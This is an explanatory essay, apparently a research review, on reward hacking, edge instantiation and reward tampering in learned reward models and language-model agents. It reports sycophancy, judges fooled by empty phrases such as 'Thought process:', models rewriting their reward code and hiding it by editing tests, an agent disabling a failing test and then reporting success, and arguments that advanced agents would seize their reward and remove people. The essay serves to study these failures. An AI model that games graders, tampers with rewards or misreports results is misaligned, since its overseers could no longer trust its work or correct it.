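Developers would still have to estimate ρ from answers that people have judged. Suppose the proxy has a variance of 1 apart from a one-in-a-billion answer, which it overrates by a million. That answer adds about 1,000 to the variance and lowers a correlation of 0.88 to about 0.03, but it would almost certainly not appear among a few thousand judged answers.

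## Are exploits of learned reward models cases of edge instantiation?

Some exploits of learned reward models are cases of edge instantiation, but most are milder and more mundane than the examples theorists of utility functions had in mind. In the clearest case, a language model being trained on reasoning problems stopped solving them and wrote little more than "Thought process:" or "Solution", because the model grading it often marked such answers correct. Few other known exploits are that extreme. Several come from mistakes by human raters, or from a reward model's errors on outputs unlike its training data.

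### Why the top-scoring option tends to be strange

Yudkowsky argues that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values, a point he credits to Stuart Russell. For example, maximizing human safety would drive human freedom to zero. Or suppose a machine's goal is to make as many smiling faces as possible, and faces of any size count. A kilogram of material makes one face weighing a kilogram or a thousand weighing a gram each, so the machine gets the highest count by making the smallest objects that still qualify.

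Edge instantiation is a worse problem than ambiguity. A travel agent who hears "Sydney" and books a flight to Sydney, Nova Scotia, has misunderstood the request, but the result isn't extreme, and another agent might well guess right. A maximizer will systematically favor the extremes of whatever the objective allows.

Nick Bostrom's term "perverse instantiation" covers any case in which a machine satisfies its stated goal in a way that violates its makers' intentions. Yudkowsky treats edge instantiation as a special case in which the top-scoring option is extreme and the makers overlooked it. His argument assumes that a machine doesn't automatically care what its makers meant and that human values are too complex to write out in full. The argument needs the second assumption because an extreme score on a complete measure of what we value would be just what we want.

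Yudkowsky expected the obvious repairs to fail. For example, a machine built to fill a cauldron might flood the workshop because its score rises with the amount of water. If its owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it could use those 50 kilograms to build helpers, which build more helpers and flood the workshop anyway. Forbidding the best-scoring option leaves the next-best one, which is probably at another edge. Yudkowsky calls this the nearest unblocked strategy.

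Satisficing, or settling for a good enough result, doesn't obviously help either. Suppose the score is 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Pouring in four buckets might succeed 99.9% of the time, while an army of machines that keeps refilling the cauldron, causing a flood, succeeds 99.99% of the time. A machine that maximizes expected utility would choose the army. If the owner instead tells it to accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.999, the army still qualifies. Another part of the machine could then select that plan for an unrelated reason, such as its taking up the least disk space.

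Yudkowsky saw three main ways to avoid edge instantiation: an objective that covers everything people care about, a machine that stops short of extremes at every stage of its reasoning, or a machine that avoids large effects. A reward model fitted to broad human judgments comes closest to the first, because raters can react to any feature they notice. But his claim was about objectives that people "formalize or teach", so he didn't exempt learned ones.

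### A test for real cases

His definition suggests three conditions for calling an exploit edge instantiation: the winning output is extreme on some feature, the designers did not foresee it, and the search for a high score produced it.

To count as edge instantiation, an output has to be extreme in some feature other than its score, such as length, because every top-scoring output has an extreme score. Whether it was unforeseen is a matter of degree, since designers may know about a general risk and still be surprised by the form it takes. The search must also have produced the output, which rules out outputs that the system gave just as often before optimization and outputs that a researcher typed in by hand.

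### When people approved of the wrong thing

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Human evaluators judged its attempts on video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

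Training for approval produced this trick, which the researchers apparently hadn't expected, since they added the lines only afterwards. But the position of the robot's hand wasn't extreme. The evaluators did approve of what they saw, so the reward model wasn't at fault.

The best-known failure of this kind in a commercial product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday and monitored early use over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

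OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The sycophantic update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

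Suppose, for example, that the primary signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the signal from users' reactions gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.94 to 0.72. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.70, although neither signal has changed.

OpenAI's checks before the release didn't catch the problem. Automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the release.

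The GPT-4o update is a weak example of edge instantiation. The model was noticeably more flattering than before, but not clearly at an extreme, and OpenAI reversed the change within days. OpenAI had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time. It names several possible causes, so we can't attribute the change to the new reward signal alone. The company's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback". On that account, users' reactions fairly measured what they liked in the moment but left out how the model affected them over time. This is the familiar problem of a proxy that omits something people value.

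### When the reward model missed something

The endless Pong rallies that Christiano and colleagues reported meet the test better. The reward predictor had learned only from clips of an untrained player, who probably lost many points and won few. The policy trained on it learned to avoid losing points but not to score.

Nobody had constrained the length of a rally in Pong, and rallies became extremely long, as Russell's observation would lead us to expect. The researchers called such behavior bizarre, and they could confirm that it was bad because they had the game's real score. All three conditions hold, although the behavior only made the game tedious.

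In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) extended the method to nine games and gave the agents recordings of expert play to start from. They also report some reward hacking. In the game Private Eye, agents trained on the learned reward did much worse than agents that only imitated the expert, unless the reward model had also learned from comparisons that automatically favored the expert's clips. A low score doesn't establish edge instantiation, because an agent may also play badly when its reward is too noisy to learn from. Only the agent's behavior in the game can show whether it has gone to some extreme.

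The degenerate summaries that Stiennon and colleagues obtained under the strongest optimization are a mixed case. The summaries were far from anything the starting policy would normally write, but the researchers had reason to expect this kind of problem, and their KL penalty was partly meant to prevent it.

Growing answer length is the most familiar exploit. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, cite a 2023 study of it by Singhal and colleagues and also report an example of their own. They trained a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 against a reward model, using several standard algorithms. With one of these, the average answer became 47% longer. The model's win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 15.8% to 26.4%, but only from 15.5% to 21.4% after a correction for length, so a little over half of the improvement remained.

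Optimization clearly drives this growth in length, but the growth has been well known for years, and answers that are 50% longer are hardly a weird extreme. The policy improved at the same time.

Huang and colleagues describe a more drastic failure, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept exploiting this until training collapsed. The collapse suggests that the policy ended up apologizing whatever the question was, which would be edge instantiation on a small scale. This is a single illustration without measurements, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

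### When graders reward almost nothing

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) came across the exploit they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* when a training run went wrong. The policy was learning to answer questions with known answers. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether each response matched the reference answer, and the policy received a reward of 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no". During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), while the KL divergence from the starting policy surged. The policy had begun to write only phrases that introduce a solution, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", and the judge consistently accepted them.

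The researchers then fed ten such responses by hand to a range of judges. Some were opening phrases in several languages, and others were just a blank space or a punctuation mark. On a set of questions from many subjects, the judges wrongly accepted them at these rates:

| Judge | Average over ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
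| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

A larger judge wasn't necessarily safer. Qwen2.5's 72-billion-parameter version accepted these responses far more often than its 7-billion-parameter version did.

The original training run is the best example of edge instantiation among these cases. The responses had almost no content, the researchers discovered the problem only when training collapsed, and the policy got there by optimizing its reward. (The later tests show how common the weakness is, but people chose those responses, so they don't show what a policy would find.)

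The run also illustrates Yudkowsky's point about satisficing. Since the reward can't exceed 1, an empty phrase never scores higher than a correct solution that the judge accepts. But training raises the average reward, which depends on how often the judge accepts an answer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" for 67% of the questions in this set. A policy that can solve only 40% of them, and gets no reward for wrong answers, would score higher by writing "Thought process:" every time.

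Zhao and colleagues also developed a patch. They generated solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, labeled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples for a judge. The resulting judges accepted almost none of the ten test responses on the questions above, and at most about 5% on a second set. None of the ten was among the new examples, so the judges had learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases. The smaller judge agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers, so it wasn't rejecting everything.

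This apparent counterexample does not test Yudkowsky's prediction that patches only move the problem elsewhere, because the prediction is about what a search finds after the patch. The ten old responses can show only that the old loophole has closed. Testing the prediction would require training a new policy against the patched judge.

### When researchers plant the exploit

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. The most extreme reward in the study gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a further penalty for long responses. The reward did not depend on the image or the question. After training, a separate model classified 45% to 68% of responses as reward hacking, depending on the training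 algorithm and the size of the trained model.

This result shows that reinforcement learning can push a policy toward a fixed template when that template scores highest. It doesn't meet the test, because the researchers planted the winning sentence and the reward was a hand-written rule. The rule also gave partial credit for getting close, which made the sentence easier to find.

One of their rewards in the same experiments counted the words a response shared with a reference answer. They then added points for mentioning things visible in the image and a penalty for unsupported content, using keyword lists for both. This should have encouraged the model to look at the image, but the rate of hacking rose slightly at all four model sizes, from 25.5% to 27.7% for the smallest and from 11.9% to 14.1% for the largest. A model could collect the extra points by naming objects without using them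 in its answer.

This resembles the nearest unblocked strategy, since a rule meant to improve the reward opened a new way to exploit it. The effect is small: 2.2 percentage points, or about seven responses on 320 test questions, although the direction was the same at every size. On a separate task about charts, Yao and colleagues checked the visual evidence with a large vision model instead of keywords, and the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The difference may be due to the better check or to the change of task.

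### How do these exploits compare with the classical examples?

The cauldron and smiley-face examples involve different mistakes. A flood really does score well when the score counts water, so the cauldron machine is following its objective as written. The smiley-face machine generalizes wrongly from the pictures it learned from.

Most exploits of learned reward models are more like the smiley faces, in that the grader is wrong about an input that differs from the ones it handles well. No literal reading of "does this response match the reference answer?" makes a colon a correct answer, and no reading of "which answer do people prefer?" makes an apology the best reply to everything. Zhao and colleagues found that judges were much harder to fool when they saw only the reference answer and the response, without the question. Removing the question doesn't change what counts as a correct answer,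 so this is more evidence that the fault was in the judge and not in the wording of its task. The robot hand and the GPT-4o update fit neither pattern, since people did approve of the behavior.

The consequences were also far smaller than a flood or a solar system full of faces, partly because these systems could do very little. Huang and colleagues limited chat answers to 512 tokens, and Yao and colleagues limited theirs to 256, so the worst possible output was a short piece of bad text. Another reason may be that broad human judgments constrain many features at once. Raters can mark down a summary for being rude, false or ungrammatical, whereas the cauldron machine's score depended only on water.

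The most extreme exploits were the easiest to notice. A policy that answers every question with "Solution" ruins a training run, and the developers look for the cause. The GPT-4o update, which was much less extreme, passed its tests and reached the public. For present systems, an exploit's extremeness is therefore a poor predictor of how much harm it will do.

### Are the exploits mild because the optimizers are weak?

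Mild early cases fit Yudkowsky's account. He called the problem "much less severe for nonadvanced agents" because they have fewer options, and he warned that the first cases might look harmless and easy to patch, leading developers to think wrongly that they had solved it. If a machine rewarded for smiles can only tell jokes, it will tell jokes and seem to work well. Its objective may already rank molecular smiley faces above happy people, but nobody will find out until the machine can make them.

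If he is right about this, the mildness of today's exploits doesn't count for or against his argument, because people who expect graders to improve along with the systems they grade would also predict it. To tell the two views apart, we would need to make the policy stronger while keeping the grader fixed.

Yao and colleagues did something like this with a reward that gave 3 points for refusing a risky request but only 1.5 for answering a harmless one, which encourages needless refusals. The share of responses classified as hacking fell from 42.6% for a policy with 2 billion parameters to 18.3% for one with 32 billion. Gao and colleagues had also found that a larger policy didn't overoptimize its reward model any sooner. These results count against the idea that a bigger model always exploits its reward more.

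These results are less informative about Yudkowsky's concern that a stronger system will find exploits that a weaker one can't. Even the smallest model can discover that refusing earns reward, and 54.9% of the largest model's responses were worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning.

Better graders should help, and o1 and Claude 4 rejected nearly all of the empty answers in the first set of questions. But optimization favors whichever response the judge wrongly accepts most often, so the average over ten responses understates the risk. On the second set, o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time. This empty phrase would earn less reward than a real attempt on questions the policy usually solves, but more on questions it solves less than 10.8% of the time. A judge that is safe for training on easy problems may therefore not be safe on hard ones.

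## Do trained systems tamper with the source of their reward?

Trained systems sometimes tamper with the source of their reward, though most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers gave the system access to the scoring mechanism. Specification gaming, which doesn't alter the mechanism, occurs in many more settings. Theorists predicted tampering long before anyone could test language models for it. Their arguments suggest that tampering depends on how a system values the future and on what its actions can affect.

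### Two ways to value the future

An agent that maximizes a reward signal has a reason to take control of whatever produces the signal. Researchers often call this wireheading. In a 1954 experiment, rats that could press a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centers became addicted and forgot to eat and sleep. The classical reply is that an agent can instead judge every possible future by its current utility function, so it gains nothing by changing that function.

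Suppose a warehouse robot earns one point for each parcel it delivers, as counted by a program. The robot can either deliver ten parcels or deliver none and alter the program to report 1,000. An agent that maximizes the reported count will alter the program, because 1,000 is more than 10. An agent that judges both options by its present utility function will deliver the parcels, because that function values actual deliveries. Both agents correctly predict that the altered program would report 1,000, but only the first treats that report as success.

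Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, express the difference in one index. If R(S; θ) is the reward that a function with settings θ gives to a state of the world S, the two agents maximize:

signal maximizer: the sum over future times t of R(S_t; θ_t)

present-utility maximizer: the sum over future times t of R(S_t; θ_now)

They credit the present-utility design to Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for machines that could rewrite any part of their own code.

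This design has a drawback if the present function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues describe a simulated agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the reward function at first favors rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent visits, and the agent can also change the settings. A signal maximizer makes the function reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. A present-utility maximizer avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks if it foresees how a new function would change its later behavior. Omohundro had argued in 2008 that agents would protect their goals in this way. Everitt and colleagues count avoiding the user as tampering too, because it blocks a correction.

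Everitt and colleagues also describe a present-utility maximizer, which plans as if its current goal will never change and so has no reason to cause or prevent a change. In the example, it doesn't avoid the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds. They suggest that the training algorithm may affect which kind of agent developers get. Q-learning, a standard method, may naturally produce agents that ignore changes to their goals, while some variants of a related method called SARSA may produce agents that plan around them.

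### Tampering with the function, the feedback and the inputs

Tampering with the reward function means changing the program that computes the reward, or changing its output. Tampering with the feedback means improperly influencing the data or updates that people use to train that program. Everitt and colleagues treat feedback tampering as a form of reward function tampering, since it also leaves the agent with the wrong reward function.

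Tampering with the inputs leaves the reward function intact but gives it false information. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car discovers a fault in its location system that lets it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving.

Input tampering is close to specification gaming. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the two by the link between the facts that matter for the task and the reward function's input. An agent tampers if it changes this link beyond the range its designers intended, and games the function if it instead finds a situation that the function rewards too highly. The robot hand that fooled Christiano and colleagues' evaluators is a borderline case. It changed what the video showed about the object, but only by moving in front of the camera, which a hand may do in ordinary use.

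A present-utility maximizer can still tamper with its inputs. If the warehouse robot's current function counts parcels in a camera image, a photograph of 1,000 parcels placed in front of the camera scores 1,000. Hibbard proposes applying the function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead. A robot that has put up a photograph believes that it has delivered nothing, so it gets no reward for the photograph. Everitt and colleagues find that this can work if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly.

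### What changes when the reward is learned

A learned reward function is supposed to change in response to what people say and do, but an agent that pursues the function while still learning it can influence those people. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study such agents in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They call the learning process riggable if the agent's choice of policy changes the reward function it learns on average.

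The running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. In the simulated version, a robot can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step costs 0.1. Until the robot asks a parent, it gives each career a probability of one half.

Suppose the robot knows that both parents would say "doctor". If it asks, it can earn at most 1. If it goes straight to the money without asking, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, so it avoids its parents. By the standard they would have given it, this earns −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

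Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the robot knows this. It walks to its mother, hears the answer it expected, and returns for the money, earning 9.5. It could have earned 9.9 by going straight to the money. The detour is a waste whichever career is right, but the robot makes it because only the conversation can change its goal to the easier one.

A process can pass the test for rigging and still be open to manipulation. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals. Each goal still has a one-half chance, but the agent now wants its own side to lose, which is much easier. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts that the agent can discover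 but not alter.

They show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable with a counterfactual. The agent pursues the reward that people would have written down if nobody had switched the agent on, rather than the one they will write down in an hour. It can still interfere with the people, but doing so gives it no information about what they would have written. However, developers want to be able to correct mistakes, and a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Everitt and colleagues add that a counterfactual agent might ignore a real correction if people would not have made it in the imagined case.

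Standard RLHF limits this problem because it rewards each answer only with the score from the current, frozen reward model. Misleading answers can still corrupt the feedback used to train the next reward model, but the training algorithm doesn't reward a policy for making that model more lenient, so it doesn't directly reward planning to corrupt the feedback.

### The argument that advanced agents will intervene

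*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent would have a reason to tamper with its reward even if its designers always sent the right one. When people send a large reward because something about the world pleases them, the agent has to work out what pleased them. It may conclude that the goal is for the reward to be sent, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

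In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument by imagining a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent can hypothesize that its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera reads. Both hypotheses fit all its past experience because the two numbers have always matched. If the agent ever makes them differ, it will find that the reward follows the camera.

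The argument depends on six assumptions:

1. The agent can form hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person can.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't begin with a strong bias toward the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
5. It is possible for such an agent to gain secure control of its reward.
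6. The agent could defeat the people who would try to stop it.

Cohen and Hutter present the argument to general readers in The Decoder and conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of such an agent. An agent whose goal is to keep the camera reading 1 forever would have an incentive to remove every threat to the camera, including people.

An invented example shows how much the assumption about planning depends on the agent's time horizon. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.6 a day, controlling the camera's reading would earn 1 a day, and a test takes one day and earns nothing. An agent that has 1,000 days left and considers the two hypotheses equally likely expects 600 from working and about 799 (999 × 0.8) from testing first. An agent that has five days left and considers the camera hypothesis a billion times less likely expects 3 from working and 2.4 from testing first,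 so it doesn't test.

Cohen agrees that some agents would not meet the assumptions. For a chess program, "I get rewarded for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving a computer on Earth that could be made to report a win, so the program would never investigate the second. He has also designed an agent to violate the assumption about planning. The paper discusses several possible ways to avoid tampering, including agents that care only about the near future, agents that imitate people, and quantilizers, but raises concerns about all of them.

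Cohen's interviewers suggested showing the agent false readings during training and telling it that those don't count. He replied that the signal for "this doesn't count" would become part of the mechanism. The agent could then suppose that its reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone has sent that signal. But he thought it was worth investigating whether developers could make the unwanted hypothesis too complicated for an agent ever to consider.

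A more basic objection is that the assumptions mostly concern what an agent can work out, while the conclusion depends on what it wants. A person can know that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it. Cohen answers that an agent's deeper motives don't matter if it tries to get as much reward as possible. But Alex Turner, among others, disputes that training on a reward produces a system that tries to do this. The argument also fits an agent that keeps receiving rewards and plans far ahead to get more, not a chatbot that developers deploy without its reward model.

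The argument also does not predict that present systems will tamper. Cohen thinks an agent would have to take over the world to make tampering worthwhile, because people would switch it off if it did anything less. Good behavior from weaker systems is therefore little evidence against his argument, and minor tampering by a system that people can easily switch off is not quite what he predicts.

### What happened in tests

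Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic carried out the best-known early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist to conceal unfinished work. They then gave the model a task it had not been trained on, with access to a mock copy of its own training code, including the reward function.

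The model that had completed the curriculum rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those 45, it also altered tests that could have revealed the change. A model trained only to be helpful, without the curriculum, never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, we would expect about 137 cases in that many trials, so chance can't explain the difference.

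Denison and colleagues also retrained the model not to game the early tasks, which made tampering less common but didn't eliminate it. Adding harmlessness training didn't prevent it either. The experiment shows that a model that learns to game easy tasks can go on to tamper with its reward, even if tampering was never rewarded. But a signal maximizer would presumably have rewritten its reward far more often than once in 730 opportunities, so the result doesn't show that the model had become one.

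More recently, researchers have rewarded tampering directly. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four "vulnerability games", training tasks with a loophole the model isn't told about. One exposes a field containing the model's score. The model can exploit the others by behaving safely only when the situation looks like a test, copying text to do well on an automatic measure, or overstating how correct its answers are. Models often learned to use the loopholes, and sometimes their ordinary task performance stayed the same or improved, so a developer who monitored only performance could miss the problem.

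These exploits also spread to student models trained on the outputs of a model that used them. In several cases, they were harder to remove when models had learned them through reinforcement learning than when models had learned them by imitation. *Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs* (2025), which appears to be an earlier account of the same project, called them "generalizable skills". The 2026 paper says more cautiously that they transfer "in structured but limited ways". Training rewarded these exploits, so the result shows that models can learn to tamper when rewarded for it, which is a weaker finding than Denison's.

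Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, small simulated worlds that DeepMind researchers designed in 2017. In one of them, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can also alter its own observations so that every tomato looks watered. The observed reward counts tomatoes that appear watered, and the hidden reward counts those that really are. Four models, with no training on the task, earned these averages:

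| Model | Hidden reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3.64 | 10.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.41 | 13.26 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.78 | 7.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Approximate maximum | 15 | 55 |

Three of the models appear to have tampered with their observations, but the scores don't show that they meant to. Çağatan and Zhao inferred the tampering from the gap between the two rewards. Their prompts didn't mention the goal, the reward or any safety rule, so a model could have altered its observations by accident while moving around. No model came near the observed reward of about 55 that a model set on tampering could have earned.

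Another of their tests shows that scores can be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking seemed to accept being switched off, the safe behavior, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off switch for an object to collect.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in a real security incident seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an evaluation's scorer worked.

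### How common is tampering compared with specification gaming?

No experiment gives a general rate for tampering or gaming, and the available figures come from very different tasks. Çağatan and Zhao's work allows a rough comparison within one set of environments. Without any training, all four models earned more observed than hidden reward in a world where they could take a forbidden shortcut while a supervisor was away, and three of the four did so in the tomato world. Apparent tampering was therefore nearly as widespread as gaming when altering the observations took only a few moves. Denison's model had to rewrite code to tamper, and it did so about 0.14% of the time, even after a curriculum designed to encourage gaming.

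The evidence from training is more one-sided, with many results showing gaming and only a few showing tampering. Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in four of their worlds, none of which allowed tampering. In a boat race that rewarded passing arrows in the right direction, models of every size learned to move back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero, while completing laps would have earned about 50. The untrained models had shown no such gap, so optimization produced the gaming.

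In Everitt and colleagues' analysis, an agent can have a reason to tamper with the scoring mechanism only if its actions can affect that mechanism and the change raises its reward. A policy that only outputs text for a frozen reward model to score can't alter that model. An agent that can run programs and edit files has more opportunities to tamper, especially if those files include the tests that score its work.

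## Does it matter that a reward model scores outputs and not states of the world?

The distinction matters as long as developers score one output at a time, because training then doesn't reward a policy for influencing later events. Much of this protection disappears when developers score long sequences of actions or their results, as they now often do with agents that write software.

A utility function U(h) scores a history h, everything that happens in the world over time, while a reward model r(x,y) scores only an answer y to a prompt x. To act on U, a machine also needs a model of the world, and U has to be defined in that model's terms. If the machine's job is to make diamonds, someone has to specify which arrangements in its model count as diamonds, and specify it again if the machine replaces its physics with a better theory. A reward model can score a paragraph about diamonds without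 any such definition.

The consequences of an answer still affect its score, but only as far as raters foresee them. If most raters don't know that bleach damages silk, an answer that recommends bleach can score highly, and the score won't drop when someone follows the advice and ruins a shirt.

Training on each answer's score separately also removes an incentive to influence what the user does next. Suppose a tutoring chatbot can explain a proof in full, which scores 0.8 and ends the conversation. It can also leave out a step, which scores 0.6 and leads the student to come back with an easy question, whose answer scores 0.9. If developers treat each answer as a complete episode, training favors the full explanation, by 0.8 to 0.6. If they add up the same reward model's scores over the conversation, training favors leaving out the step, by 1.5 to 0.8.

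### Approval-directed agents

In 2014, three years before his experiments with human comparisons, Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. At chess, it makes the moves that its overseer thinks are good, even if other moves would win more often. Its decisions can therefore be only as good as the overseer's judgment.

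Christiano accepted this limit because he expected milder failures in return. The overseer has to judge only the next action, while someone who defines good outcomes for a very powerful machine may have to evaluate the entire future. If an apathetic overseer rates carelessly, the agent will probably act half-heartedly, and the overseer can notice and correct it. A machine with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, would have a reason to hide the mistake.

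The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives. If the overseer instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.9 and a fatal crossing −100, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so the agent takes the detour. Reward models are also prone to underweighting rare disasters, since pairwise comparisons don't record how strong a preference is.

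Christiano later wrote about "act-based" agents in the same spirit. In a comment on Arbital, a wiki that covers AI safety, he wrote that Yudkowsky objected to his optimism about how well such agents would withstand errors. The objection seems to have been about how a predictor of human judgments would generalize, which would make it similar to the smiley-face argument.

Another weakness is that an answer influences the person who rates it, so a wide enough search may find an action whose description misleads or manipulates the overseer. The overseer therefore has to be more capable than the process that proposes actions, which Christiano's iterated amplification is meant to ensure. RLHF for chatbots is close to an approval-directed design, with a reward model to predict the ratings, but contractors compare answers much more quickly than Christiano's idealized overseer would.

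### One coding task under three schemes

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong total when a customer uses two discount codes, so one of its 20 tests fails. A coding agent can attempt a real fix, which works 60% of the time. Or it can first change a settings file so that the failing test no longer runs, then make a harmless edit and report that every test passes.

A reviewer could rate each proposed edit before anything runs. A plausible fix gets 0.8 whether or not it would work. The change to the settings file gets 0.3, because the reviewer sees neither harm in it nor a reason for it. The agent therefore scores lower with this change than with a plausible fix, even though nobody has recognized the change as cheating.

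The reviewer could instead rate the whole transcript, a log of everything the agent did and observed. Suppose a log scores 0.9 if it ends in success, 0.2 if it ends in failure, and 0 if the reviewer spots the disabled test. The real fix has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If the reviewer overlooks the disabled test 80% of the time, disabling it has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Training then reinforces the early change to the settings file because it led to the success at the end.

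Finally, a program could check the repository the agent leaves behind and give a reward of 1 if no test fails. The real fix then gets 0.6 on average, while disabling the test always gets 1.

| Agent's strategy | Rating of each edit | Rating of the transcript | Test of the final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt a real fix | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Disable the failing test | 0.30 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

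Running a protected copy of the tests would make it pointless to disable a test, but code that handles only the tested cases would still pass. A test suite is also a specification that somebody had to write.

A reviewer who rates a transcript still computes a score of the form r(x,y), but y now includes the agent's observations as well as its actions. Dewey defined a history as a sequence of actions and observations, so the score is much like a utility function over a small part of the world. Whether the classical worries apply therefore depends more on how many of an action's consequences affect the score, and how far back training assigns credit, than on the name "reward model".

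### How much would a designer have to specify?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. They call such objectives consequentialist. Deontological objectives score the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to imitate what people do. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer could reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

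In this model, every outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1, and the designer gives the agent a proxy reward for outcomes. The agent knows exactly how likely each outcome is under each policy and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between two values. The higher one, the "contemporary value", is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the world or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over, which is useless but harmless. The lower one, the "primordial value", is the best expected true reward from fully optimizing a reward function that has nothing to do with the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot that maximized a random network's response to its camera images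 might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Marklund and colleagues have in mind settings where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher.

One of their examples is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to prevent shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid then has fewer outages but is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

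Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information the proxy must contain about the true reward. In the simplest case, outcomes are either safe or unsafe. Let s be the share of outcomes that are safe, p the chance that any particular outcome turns out to be achievable, and v the probability of a safe result that the designer requires. Then:

bits of information ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

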